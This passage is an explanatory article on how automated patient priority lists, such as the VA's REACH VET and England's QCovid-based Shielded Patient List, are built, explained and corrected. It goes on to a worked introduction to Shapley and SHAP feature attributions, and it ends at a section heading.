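# Explaining automated patient selection decisions to clinicians

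## What an automated patient list decides and what can be explained about it

A priority list contains the patients a health service has chosen, and often ranked, for something scarce or urgent, such as a vaccine, a donor liver, an operation or a call from a nurse. Many health services now produce these lists by computer, running a rule or a model over patients' records. A clinician then reviews the result and may accept a listing or override it by adding, removing or moving a patient. To do either sensibly, the reviewer needs some account of why the patient is there.

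The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run REACH VET, a programme that lists patients at high risk of suicide, since April 2017. Every month a model scores the health records of VA patients and picks out the 0.1% with the highest predicted risk. Coordinators at each hospital receive the names on a dashboard (Government Executive, *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*, 2025) and work with each patient's own clinicians to contact the patient and draw up a safety plan. A clinician may well be surprised to find a patient on the list. According to slides from the Veterans Health Administration, the VA's hospital arm, only 30% of the listed patients had been identified as high risk from clinical signs and symptoms. The clinician cannot tell from the name alone whether the model picked up a pattern that everyone had missed, the record contains a mistake, or the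 model puts a lot of weight on something that hardly matters for this patient.

### From record to list

A list starts with whatever the health service has recorded. REACH VET uses data such as recent suicide attempts, certain prescriptions, emergency visits and diagnoses of depression or bipolar disorder. England's Shielded Patient List identified people at the highest risk from COVID-19. According to Reynolds's *How we created the Shielded Patient List*, it drew on GP and hospital records and on spreadsheets in which hospitals named patients to add or remove.

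If a formula needs a patient's weight and nobody has recorded one, the system has to fill in a default value, such as the population average, which the formula then treats exactly as it would treat a measurement. Human reviewers can instead leave the question open. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports that the clinicians who checked VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials, had instructions to treat anything missing from the chart as "not established rather than assuming a value for it". A scoring formula usually cannot do this, so a reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell which parts of it rest on assumed values.

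Next the system applies its rule or model, which gives each patient either a yes or no, or a score. If it gives a score, someone has to choose a cut-off, the score or rank that separates the patients on the list from those left off. Some cut-offs are fixed scores. *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events* describes a US programme that gave patients a nurse and a social worker to manage their care. It flagged anyone whose risk of hospital admission or death within six months was above 13%. REACH VET takes the top 0.1% of veterans by score, so its cut-off moves as scores change. A veteran can drop off the list because other veterans' scores went up, even if nothing in their own record changed.

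Staffing also affects where the threshold is set. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Risk Categories for Prioritising Patients*, a study of how hospital pharmacists choose whose medication history to take first, describes two ways of setting it. A department can look back at the scores at which errors and harm occurred, or it can flag about as many patients as its priorities and needs allow, which earlier research put at roughly the top 20% to 30%. In that hospital, 61% of patients met at least one high-risk criterion. A list that long does little to prioritise patients, so the study looked at requiring three or more criteria instead. When a clinician asks why a patient is on the list, part of the true answer may therefore be that the list had enough places, which has nothing to do with the patient.

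Finally, staff review the patients on the list. In the US care-management programme, nurses or social workers screened each flagged patient with an assessment tool before enrolment. OSF HealthCare, another US provider, scores patients on factors such as their other illnesses and recent hospital stays to place them in one of three programmes. According to *Increasing access to care through digital health for the Medicaid population*, its staff then check whether patients are suitable for the most intensive programme and turn away, for example, those with a current substance abuse problem. An explanation of the score would not help a patient whom staff turn away at this stage.

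### Four kinds of selector

What a reviewer can learn depends heavily on the selector, the rule or model in the middle of this process.

The simplest selectors are fixed clinical rules. The Shielded Patient List worked largely this way. For example, it included patients who had ever had an organ transplant, and patients who had a certain condition and were taking a certain medicine. Naming the rule and the record entries that met it fully explains such a listing, because nothing else affected the result.

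Point scores and statistical models add things up. A care-management programme for Medicaid patients (Medicaid is the US public insurance for people on low incomes) once gave points for diabetes, asthma, heart failure, eight or more medications, three or more outpatient providers and past hospital visits, among other factors. *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* recounts how the programme later dropped the points in favour of indicators of avoidable cost and predicted risk. A statistical model does much the same sum with weights that come from past data. The REACH VET model is a logistic regression with 61 variables, and its weights date from 2017, according to Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*. In general form:

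z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆₁x₆₁

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is an item of the patient's data and each b is its weight. A bigger z always gives a bigger risk, so ranking patients by the sum z produces the same list as ranking them by risk. Anyone with the weights and the record could redo the calculation by hand, but it takes 61 multiplications, which is more than a busy clinician will do.

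Machine-learned models do not usually reduce to a sum like this. The VA's successor model, REACH VET 2.0, takes in 650 predictors and uses ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of many models, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. CORONET, a British tool that helps decide whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19, is a random forest. It averages the results of many decision trees to give a score from 0 to 3, and recommends admission above 1.0. Because a random forest has no single list of weights to read off, CORONET's developers run a second calculation to estimate how much each item raised or lowered a given patient's score. Each of these estimates is called a feature attribution.

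The label "machine learning" is a poor guide to what can be explained about an automated patient list, and it matters less to the reviewer than whether the result can be recomputed. The VA credits the Harvard researcher Ronald Kessler with bringing machine learning to the original REACH VET because he used a lasso, a regression that penalises large weights and drives many of them to zero, to cut 381 variables to 61. The resulting model was still a weighted sum.

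Finally, language models can read the free text of clinical notes and write a recommendation with reasons. TrialGPT 2.0 does this for clinical trials, sorting patient-trial pairs into categories, the highest of which is "Highly Recommended". The model generates the written reasons too, and they may not match what produced the recommendation, even though its output looks the most like a colleague's explanation.

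### Three questions behind "why?"

A reviewer who asks why a patient is on a list may want to know which data the system used, how those data produced the result, or whether the rule is a good one. Someone who answers one of these questions can easily believe they have answered all three.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that a US hospital used to select patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict health care costs, and it automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. If a doctor asked about a selected patient, the claims could be free of errors and the score could be correctly above the cut-off. But the programme was meant for people with complex health needs, and the algorithm's target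 (the outcome a model is built to predict) was cost. Because the US spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, Black patients at the cut-off had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A Black patient just below the cut-off could therefore easily be sicker than a White patient just above it, even if every claim and calculation was correct. Knowing that cost is a bad target also doesn't tell a doctor whether a particular patient's claims contain a mistake.

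For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave doctors background information and asked them to consider enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random within each score band would have made this share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have made it 26.9%. Other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the doctors' judgement. Still, the figures show little sign that the doctors' review corrected the rule, even with the extra information.

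Clinicians' objections to TrialGPT 2.0 can be divided in a similar way. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) analysed the comments that clinicians left when they disagreed with a "Highly Recommended" match. Some objections concerned facts, such as the wrong condition or biomarker. In other cases the patient was technically eligible, but the clinician thought the trial offered too little benefit, was too toxic or did not fit what the patient wanted. A better explanation of how the system had read the notes might have resolved an objection about a biomarker, but it would not have resolved an objection that the trial was unsuitable for an eligible patient.

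### Explaining a case and explaining a model

A case explanation (called local in the technical literature) describes why one patient got one result, while a model explanation (global) describes how the system treats patients in general. Reviewers mostly see case explanations, which cannot reveal some faults. In 2024 the news organisation The Fuller Project reported that the REACH VET model gave extra weight to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but to no group of women, as *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) recounts. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. Even a flawless case explanation for a woman who had suffered both would mention neither, because neither was among the model's 61 variables. Only someone who looked at the whole list of variables,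 with a clinician's idea of what ought to be on it, would notice. The VA has since added both factors to version 2.0.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the result, rather than a merely plausible reason for it. A faithful explanation may not be reassuring, and the result it explains may be wrong. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, showed 23 health professionals ten invented patients and CORONET's recommendation for each. One of them, Christine, needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it would have recommended discharge, and the right response was to override it. A faithful chart of its reasons would have shown COVID-19 measurements pointing towards discharge.

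Over-reliance, which researchers also call automation bias, is accepting an automated result that is wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time when working alone, but only 50% of the time when they saw incorrect AI predictions.

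Much less is known about lists in particular. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people assessed explanations from working AI systems. Nearly all the models sorted cases into classes or predicted a number, and only one produced a ranking. Findings about how doctors respond to an explained diagnosis may carry over to an explained place on a list, but a patient's place on a list, unlike a diagnosis, depends on how ill the other patients are.

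### Why wrongful exclusion is harder to notice

A reviewer can see the name of a patient wrongly included on a list and object, but when a patient is wrongly left out, there is usually no name to see and nobody responsible for looking for the omission.

Harris and his co-authors recomputed REACH VET scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the model scored about 6.28 million patients and put 6,276 of them on the list. An average of 179 of the scored patients died by suicide each month, of whom 3.4 were on the list, so Harris and his co-authors put the share of deaths off the list at 98.1%. The programme may have prevented some deaths among listed patients, which would inflate that share, but they think the effect was minimal. The list missed most deaths because suicide is very hard to predict, not because it was too short, since it had room for 35 times the number of patients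 who died. *Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk* puts only about 10% of suicide deaths in the top 1% of patients, a group ten times the size of the list. Harris and his co-authors call unlisted patients "lower-risk" rather than "low risk" because some are in great danger but fall short of the cut-off, so a clinician would be wrong to take a patient's absence from the list as reassurance.

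Some evidence suggests that people do read silence this way. In one arm of the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the AI withheld its incorrect predictions and showed a message leaving the decision to the clinicians. The clinicians had all confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction was not evidence either way about the patient. They still missed more needed treatments than they did with no AI. The comparison is loose, because a clinician whose patient is missing from a priority list typically gets no message, but the result gives little reason to expect that clinician to be more alert.

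Patients can also be excluded before any selection rule runs. NHS England (2025) apologised to 5,261 people whom it had never invited to one or more routine screening programmes, including checks for cancer. Their GP practices had not fully completed their registration, so their details never reached the screening systems. The error dated back as far as 2008 and was discovered only in 2024, when some of those affected reported that they had received no invitation, according to BBC's *Thousands miss NHS screenings due to admin error*. About 10 of them are thought to have died since, though it is unclear whether screening could have saved them. The selection rule was simple, based mostly on age and sex, and was not at fault. Explanations of individual decisions could not have helped, because the screening systems had no record of these people. Based on the count in Pulse's *More than 2,200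 GP practices affected by IT issue*, each affected practice had an average of between two and three missing patients, too few for a practice with thousands of patients to spot a pattern, which may explain the long delay.

Some services give patients another way onto the list. When the US care-management programme expanded in 2018, the health system decided to find 80% of the programme's patients through monthly scores and 20% through referrals from their own doctors. A patient the score misses can still get in if their doctor thinks to refer them.

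## How England's Shielded Patient List was built, explained and corrected

In March 2020 NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's national data systems, built England's Shielded Patient List from fixed rules about diagnoses and treatments. In February 2021 it used a statistical model called QCovid to add about 1.5 million more people. The government advised everyone on the list to stay at home, offered them help with food and medicines, and later offered them earlier vaccination. The advice was voluntary, but listing people who were not really at risk could still harm them. Whitty (2024), England's chief medical officer at the time, told the UK's COVID-19 inquiry that shielding caused distress and loneliness and made other medical care harder to provide.

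### The rules of 2020

The UK's four chief medical officers settled the criteria on 18 March 2020. The criteria, set out in *Witness Statement of Professor Dame Jenny Harries* (Harries, 2024), covered organ transplants, certain cancers and cancer treatments, severe respiratory disease, rare diseases that raise the risk of infection, strong immunosuppressive treatment, and pregnancy with significant heart disease. NHS Digital then had to translate each into the codes that hospitals and GPs use in patients' records.

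NHS Digital produced a first version of the list in two days. According to the National Audit Office's *Protecting and supporting the clinically extremely vulnerable during lockdown* (2021), an audit by Parliament's spending watchdog, this version had about 870,000 names. They came from hospital, maternity and prescription data, because NHS Digital did not yet have ready access to GP records. The hospital data were seven weeks old, and letters advising people to shield went to 30,000 people who had already died. The hospital codes were also often too vague about a patient's condition, which put 126,000 people on the list unnecessarily.

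Adding GP records, which are more specific, brought the list to about 1.3 million people by 12 April. It also introduced new errors. Pulse's *Specific groups who may have been miscoded by the clinical algorithm* lists several. Some patients had sickle cell trait, meaning they carried a single copy of the gene, which is usually harmless, but their records contained the code for sickle cell disease. The rule worked as intended, but the records were wrong. A GP who knew the patient could spot the error at once if told which code had triggered the listing.

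Patients with stable HIV and no other condition were not meant to be on the list. NHS Digital thought they were probably there because their records also contained the code "immunosuppressed". That code was not exactly a mistake, but whoever entered it did not have a shielding rule in mind. Practices also reported that patients with peripheral vascular disease, a narrowing of the arteries to the limbs, were being listed. The condition matched none of the criteria, and NHS Digital could not explain the listings without further investigation. Decisions made by fixed rules are easy to explain only if someone can see which rule matched which entry in the record, and nobody had that information to hand for these patients.

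Mistakes of this kind continued into 2021. After the criteria were widened to include adults with Down's syndrome, Pulse reported that some women carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome were on the list because the code for the fetus's condition had been entered in the mother's own record. NHS England asked practices to search for every patient with that code and correct any errors.

The criteria themselves also had gaps. The British Thoracic Society pointed out that they did not specifically name several groups of lung patients, including people on long-term ventilation. The government admitted that patients without a spleen should have been on the list from the start. Correcting a patient's record could not fix an omission like this.

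On 9 April NHS England asked GPs and hospital doctors to review the list and add or remove patients. By early May GPs had removed 107,000 people, according to Pulse, but they had added many more. By 15 May, according to the National Audit Office, GPs had added about 552,000 people and hospitals about 321,000, net of removals, which together made up 39% of the 2.2 million people on the list. Some of these patients had new diagnoses, or conditions such as kidney failure needing dialysis that the chief medical officers had only just added, so the first search had missed only some of them.

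Local judgement also varied widely. Between 12 April and 15 May the list grew by 15% in Carlisle and by 352% in Hounslow. In Liverpool the local health commissioners added about 37,000 people, which put about a tenth of the city on the list. Differences in age and health may explain part of the variation, but NHS England did not challenge local decisions. Whether a borderline patient was listed probably depended partly on where they lived, and the patient could not have learned this from the national criteria.

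### QCovid and its two cut-offs

The 2020 rules selected patients who had particular conditions. Someone who was older, obese and diabetic might have none of the listed conditions and still be in more danger than someone who had one. In May 2020 Whitty commissioned a model that could combine such factors, and researchers led by the University of Oxford built QCovid from the records of more than 8 million people during the first wave of the pandemic. The model uses age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index (BMI), the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood, and a long list of illnesses and treatments.

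DHSC and NHS Digital's *QCovid algorithm*, the government's public record of the tool, states that the underlying research used a Cox proportional hazards model. In such a model, when a patient's risk is small, each risk factor roughly multiplies it instead of adding points to a score. Some of QCovid's factors also change each other's effects, so the effect of diabetes depends on the patient's age.

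NHS Digital used two results from the model:

absolute risk = the estimated chance of catching COVID-19 and dying of it

relative risk = the patient's absolute risk ÷ the absolute risk of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors

The cut-offs were an absolute risk of 0.5% and a relative risk of 10. The chief medical officer and senior clinicians chose them because most of the people who died in the Oxford research would have scored at least this high, which put them in roughly the top 2% of the population for risk.

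NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* gives the two cut-offs one after the other without making clear whether a patient had to meet both. Hazell, Leach and Dhillon (2021), in *Shielding*, a training module for GPs, join them with "or". Dhillon was a clinical director at NHS Digital, so the module is good evidence. It also explains that some women were listed for their relative risk even though their absolute risk might be small, which could not have happened if patients had to meet both. The rule was therefore:

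list the patient if absolute risk ≥ 0.5% or relative risk ≥ 10

Because meeting either cut-off was enough, younger people could be flagged at a much lower absolute risk of death than older people. For example, a woman whose age and sex alone gave her a risk of 1 in 100,000 (an invented figure) would meet the relative cut-off at 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%, which is a fiftieth of the absolute cut-off of 0.5%. The relative cut-off comes first for anyone whose starting risk is below 0.05%. An older man with a starting risk of 0.1% would meet the absolute cut-off first, at five times that risk. Both patients would get the same "high risk" flag, although at those cut-offs the man would be fifty times as likely to die. A GP advising either of them needed to know which cut-off the patient had met.

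NHS England expected the model to add about 1.7 million people. NHS Digital's figures for 22 February 2021, reported by Pulse, show just over 1.5 million, about 275,000 of them under 40. The whole list eventually reached 3.8 million. Merrifield reported in *Data lowdown* that 820,000 people moved into the priority groups for vaccination as a result.

NHS Digital did not run the model on people under 19 or over 100, people whose risk factors could not reach a cut-off, or people already on the list. It also left out anyone whom a clinician had previously removed from the list or assessed as being at low or moderate risk, so a GP who had taken a patient off the list in 2020 did not have to do it again.

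The model could only add people to the list. A GP columnist in Pulse asked why it could not also remove those who should never have been listed. Hazell and colleagues explain that most people on the original list had stayed at home during the first lockdown, the period the researchers' data cover. Staying at home greatly reduced their deaths, so the model underestimates the danger they would face if they went out. A transplant patient could score below 0.5% for this reason, but under the module's guidance to GPs, such a patient should keep shielding. The same applied to someone newly diagnosed with one of the original conditions. In these cases, even a correctly calculated score could be a poor reason to override the listing.

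### Filling in missing data

NHS Digital filled gaps in the records with four default values:

| Missing item | Default value |
|---|---|
| BMI | 31, the midpoint of the population data then available |
| Ethnicity | The group with the highest risk (Black African) |
| Sex | The sex with the highest risk (male) |
| Postcode | The average UK deprivation score |

It also changed any BMI above 47 to 47 and any below 15 to 15, since values outside that range were likely to be mistakes. A mistyped BMI of 250 would have counted as 47, which is still in the severely obese range.

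On the advice of clinicians, the Department of Health and Social Care chose to overestimate risk to avoid leaving vulnerable people off the list. About 430,000 patients had at least one default value, according to Pulse's *Over 400,000 patients given inflated Covid risk scores due to missing data*. NHS Digital replied that it was "highly unlikely" that a single default could put someone on the list by itself. That may well be right, but a default combined with other risk factors could still put a patient on the list. Suppose a patient's recorded illnesses gave a relative risk of 6. A default that multiplied the risk by 1.7 would raise it to 10.2 and put the patient on the list. In its own account, NHS Digital accepts that some people may have been advised to shield because of default values.

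These defaults covered only the four items in the table. NHS Digital describes none for diagnoses, so the system presumably treated patients as not having any illness that nobody had coded, such as a lung disease, even though it used a cautious default when ethnicity was missing. The training module warns GPs that they might come across patients who met a cut-off but whom the central search had overlooked because of missing data.

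### A patient with past gestational diabetes

In a hypothetical case, a healthy woman of 32 receives a letter in February 2021 advising her to shield. Two years earlier, she had gestational diabetes (high blood sugar that develops during pregnancy), which went away after the birth.

QCovid has no input for gestational diabetes. According to Hazell and colleagues, the input for type 2 diabetes was used instead, so the model treated a woman with gestational diabetes on her record as if she had a lasting disease. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* (2021) explains that NHS Digital had also searched for a wider set of record codes than the Oxford researchers had used to build the model. The wider search was meant to avoid missing people, but it also made it more likely that a code would mean something different from what the researchers had studied.

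Her risk was then compared with that of other women her age. Gavin Jamie, a GP in Swindon, explained the effect in a comment under Pulse's *GPs can remove some patients with previous gestational diabetes from shielding list*. Young women have a very low background risk, so type 2 diabetes makes their relative risk look high while their absolute risk usually stays small. If the woman's ethnicity was also missing, the default would raise her relative risk further. She was added to the list if her relative risk reached 10.

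Her GP's notes might have been accurate. In other cases the mistake may have been in a record. NHS Digital said that some people "may have been identified as having diabetes" when they had only had gestational diabetes, and blamed its reliance on coded data from several systems. The model received the same wrong input either way, but a GP looking for a mistaken diabetes code would find one only if it was in the practice's own record.

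Practices noticed the pattern within days. Jamie told Pulse that roughly 20% of the new listings at his practice, which has fairly young patients, were for gestational diabetes. At a practice in York, about 100 of almost 500 new patients had gestational diabetes or no other obvious reason to shield, according to Pulse's *History of gestational diabetes prompting patients to shield under new algorithm*. NHS Digital at first replied that the model was correctly identifying these women in combination with other factors, and that Oxford had confirmed this. Two days later, Pulse reported, NHS Digital acknowledged that some of them had been wrongly treated as diabetic.

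Not every such listing was a mistake. Women who have had gestational diabetes are more likely to develop type 2 diabetes, sometimes without knowing it, and the training module considered women who were pregnant and had gestational diabetes at the time to be correctly listed. GPs therefore needed a way to tell the cases apart. The test they were given applied to women with no other significant condition and a BMI between 16 and 41, and it used HbA1c, a blood test of average sugar levels:

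- If an HbA1c taken since the birth and within the past 12 months was 47 mmol/mol or below, the woman did not need to be on the list and could ask to come off it.
- If it was 48 or above, she stayed on the list, and the GP recorded type 2 diabetes after a second test confirmed it.
- If she had not had the test, the GP arranged one and she stayed on the list until the result came back.

Many areas had paused routine blood tests because of the pandemic, so some healthy women probably stayed on the list because they had no result. Those who came off it were still called for an early vaccine. Jamie pointed out that the criteria were clear enough for a computer to apply, but there seemed to be little interest in automating the work, and it was left to individual practices.

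### What clinicians could see and do

NHS Digital added the QCovid patients directly, without asking their GPs first. NHS England's *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk*, a letter to GPs in February 2021, explained that this was faster and saved them work. GPs and hospital doctors could add or remove any patient at any time, using their own judgement or at the patient's request. The health service had learned from May 2020, when 235,000 people received shielding letters before their GPs had been told about them. This time it gave GPs a general warning, although the flag on an individual patient's record could still appear up to five working days after the patient was told.

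Vision Health's *Population Risk Assessment (England)*, a guide to one of the record systems that GPs use, describes a "high risk" entry added to the patient's record, with a comment giving the date of the assessment. If NHS Digital had used a default value, the comment also included the words "Calculated using assumed values". The software could list these patients separately, so a practice could start with the listings most likely to be wrong. But the comment did not include the assumed value, either risk figure or the illnesses used in the calculation. A GP could only guess what had been assumed from gaps in the patient's record. The comment might contain no warning for the woman with past gestational diabetes, because the error in her case was a wrong illness, not an assumed value.

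GPs could also recalculate a single patient's risk with an online calculator, the COVID-19 Clinical Risk Assessment Tool, which at the time used the same QCovid model. They entered the patient's details and got an absolute and a relative risk. A sample result from a later version gave an absolute risk of 0.0102%, explained as about 10 deaths among 100,000 people with the same characteristics, and a relative risk of 1.1. A GP could change one entry and run the calculator again to see how much the risk changed, which is a simple form of counterfactual explanation.

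A rerun could give a different answer from the original for several reasons, and they did not all mean that the listing was wrong:

- NHS Digital had used hospital and other national data as well as GP records. If the GP did not know about a patient's chemotherapy and left it out, the rerun would come out too low and the original listing would be the better guide.
- NHS Digital might have used a default where the GP knew the real value. If the patient's BMI was actually 22, the rerun would be the better guide.
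- Someone might have added or removed a diagnosis since the original search, in which case both results could have been right when they were calculated.
- From November 2021 the calculator used newer versions of QCovid, which took vaccination into account, so even identical details could give a different result.

A GP could not tell which of these applied without seeing the values NHS Digital had put into the model, and the flag did not show them. Getting the same result from the calculator did not prove that the listing was right either. The training module told GPs to enter gestational diabetes as diabetes, because the calculator had no separate option for it. A GP who followed this advice would repeat the original mistake and get the same high relative risk, and might reasonably take it as confirmation.

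GPs could remove a patient from the list only by entering a new code for low or moderate risk. Deleting the flag was not enough. NHS England also asked GPs to contact anyone they removed.

GPs could also look at patients who had been left off the list. NHS England promised them a web portal listing patients whom the model had assessed but who fell below the cut-offs, and NHS Digital reports that practices got access to these details, including whether a default had been used. Some of these patients were close to a cut-off, and a GP with more recent information could recalculate their risk or add them to the list. GPs therefore had names to check, which they usually lack when a list wrongly excludes someone. However, the portal covered only patients the model had assessed. A patient with an uncoded illness might never have looked risky enough to be assessed, so NHS Digital advised GPs to keep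 using the calculator for anyone they were worried about.

### "We are unable to tell you why"

Patients asked their GPs why they had received a letter. General Practice Content Commons' *Explainer information for patients about QCOVID*, a notice for practices to give to patients, told them "we are unable to tell you why", because the surgery could not replicate NHS Digital's analysis.

This was partly true, because the practice did not have all the same data and so could not reproduce the original calculation. But it could have told patients what the two cut-offs were, whether their result relied on assumed values, and what the calculator gave when the GP entered their details. The notice also described QCovid as calculating the risk of "getting COVID", when the listing depended on the combined risk of catching it and dying.

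GPs lacked the patient's own data as NHS Digital had used them, and this was a bigger obstacle than the model's complexity. NHS Digital's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) risk assessment* calls QCovid a model that "cannot be simply summarised", but it points readers to the published research, which gives the weight of each factor. A flag that gave the two risks, the illnesses counted and any assumed values would have answered most questions. For the woman with past gestational diabetes, the words "type 2 diabetes" would have been enough for her GP to spot the problem.

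GPs meanwhile had to deal with the calls. Lucy Martin, a GP in Dudley, told Pulse that reviewing patients again had taken her practice many hours and still had not resolved every case. Partha Kar, NHS England's adviser on diabetes, saw some good news in that the problem was overestimating risk rather than underestimating it. This is a fair point, since being listed brought earlier vaccination, but it leaves out the worry of a healthy person who has just been told they are at high risk of dying.

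There appears to be no published count of the QCovid listings that clinicians reversed. The figure of 107,000 removals comes from the 2020 review, before the model was used. In *FOI Ref* (2021), the Office for National Statistics responded to a question about how many people were becoming clinically vulnerable over time. It said it held no regular figures on additions or removals and referred the requester to NHS Digital. Even a low count would not show that the listings were right. Patients with past gestational diabetes generally had to ask to be removed, and many people who were wrongly listed had little reason to ask because the government paused shielding on 1 April 2021, about six weeks after the first letters went out.

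## How much each item of patient data contributed to a score

A GP who saw a QCovid flag on a patient's record could not tell which illnesses had contributed to it. One remedy is to show, beside each item of the patient's data, how much that item raised or lowered the score. This amount is called a feature attribution. A clinician can work out the attributions for a simple point score by hand, but even these depend on the baseline, which is the patient or population used for comparison.

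### One patient, two sets of contributions

Suppose a health service decides which patients a nurse should call by adding up points. A recent hospital admission adds 4 points and heart failure adds 3. A missing BMI adds 2 because the system fills the gap with a high default value. A patient with all three scores 9.

A patient with none of the three scores 0. Against that baseline, the admission contributed 4 points, heart failure 3 and the BMI 2.

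The baseline could instead be everyone the service looks after. Say 25% of them have had a recent admission, 50% have heart failure and 50% have no recorded BMI. An item's contribution is then the patient's points for it minus the average patient's points for it:

| Item | Patient's points | Average points | Contribution against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent admission | 4 | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 3 |
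| Heart failure | 3 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Missing BMI | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Both answers are right. The contributions 4, 3 and 2 add up to the patient's full score of 9, while 3, 1.5 and 1 add up to the 5.5 points by which the score exceeds the average. A reviewer checking the listing against the rule needs 4, 3 and 2, because those are the points in the rule. The population baseline better shows what sets this patient apart. Against that baseline, heart failure counts for half as much as the admission because so many other patients also have it.

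A chart that does not name its baseline can mislead clinicians. If the baseline is the population average, a patient without heart failure is shown −1.5 for that item. A clinician could easily read this as a deduction, although the rule never subtracts points.

QCovid's relative risk compared each patient with a person of the same age and sex, so old age by itself could raise a patient's absolute risk but not their relative risk.

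The calculation did add 2 points for BMI, but a chart that shows "BMI: +2" suggests that the patient has obesity unless it labels the value as assumed. If the patient's BMI turned out to be normal, the score would fall to 7.

### Sharing out a bonus

Now suppose the service adds 2 bonus points for patients who have both a recent admission and heart failure, perhaps because the combination is especially dangerous. The patient's score rises to 11. Neither item triggers the bonus alone, so it is unclear which one the extra points should be attributed to.

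The usual answer is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the baseline patient, who here has none of the three items and scores 0.
2. Put the three items in some order and add them one at a time, noting how much the score rises with each.
3. Do the same for every other possible order.
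4. Average the rises for each item.

Three items have six possible orders:

| Order | Admission | Heart failure | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, heart failure, BMI | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Admission, BMI, heart failure | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| BMI, admission, heart failure | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Heart failure, admission, BMI | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Heart failure, BMI, admission | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| BMI, heart failure, admission | 6 | 3 | 2 |
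| **Average** | **5** | **4** | **2** |

Whichever of admission and heart failure comes later collects the bonus. Each comes later in three of the six orders, so each ends up with half of it, 1 point. As a formula, the Shapley value of item i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of items, and the sum runs over every set S of items other than i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of items in S, and v(S) is the score when the items in S have the patient's values and all others have the baseline's. The second bracket is the rise in the score when item i joins S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the items in S come before i. For the admission, the four possible sets give:

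- nothing before it: 1/3 × 4
- heart failure only: 1/6 × 6
- BMI only: 1/6 × 4
- heart failure and BMI: 1/3 × 6

These add up to 5, as in the table.

Shapley proved that only his method meets four conditions at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets them out in modern form. First, the items' contributions must add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline. Second, two items that always change the score by the same amount must get equal contributions. Third, an item that never changes the score must get a contribution of zero. Finally, if a service adds two scores together, each item's contribution to the total must be the sum of its contributions to the two scores.

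These are reasonable conditions, but they settle the split only after someone has chosen the baseline. The 11-point patient shows how much depends on that choice:

| Baseline | Admission | Heart failure | BMI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with none of the items | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| A patient with heart failure only | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| The whole population* | 4.125 | 2.125 | 1 | 7.25 |

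*If admissions are equally common among patients with and without heart failure.

When the patient is compared with one who already has heart failure, the admission accounts for the whole bonus because nothing else triggers it. The admission accounts for the larger share of the bonus when the comparison is with the population, because it is the rarer item.

The chart of Shapley values also does not show that the score includes a bonus for a joint effect. The Shapley value divides that bonus equally, by convention. A clinician who sees 5 points for an admission might therefore expect a patient with only an admission to score 5, but that patient would score 4.

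### From point scores to machine-learned models

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the same idea to the predictions of machine-learned models. Most such models, including random forests, cannot run with an item left out, so SHAP replaces the omitted items with values from reference patients, runs the model on each resulting combination and averages the predictions. This average is v(S).

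For a weighted sum such as the z in REACH VET's formula, each item's contribution can be calculated directly as its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. For other models, the work grows quickly with the number of items, because d items have 2^d possible sets. With 61 variables, as in the original REACH VET, there would be more than two billion billion sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 20 items.

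SHAP software avoids going through every possible set of data items in two main ways. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted sum to the results. It works with any model, but a different sample can give slightly different values. TreeSHAP works only with models built from decision trees, such as random forests, and uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values.

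A reviewer also needs to know the units, because SHAP charts for risk models often show contributions to z (the log-odds), not to the risk itself. Every contribution of 1 has a bar of the same length, but one that takes z from −7 to −6 raises the risk from 0.09% to 0.25%, while one that takes z from 0 to 1 raises it from 50% to 73%.

### When items of data go together

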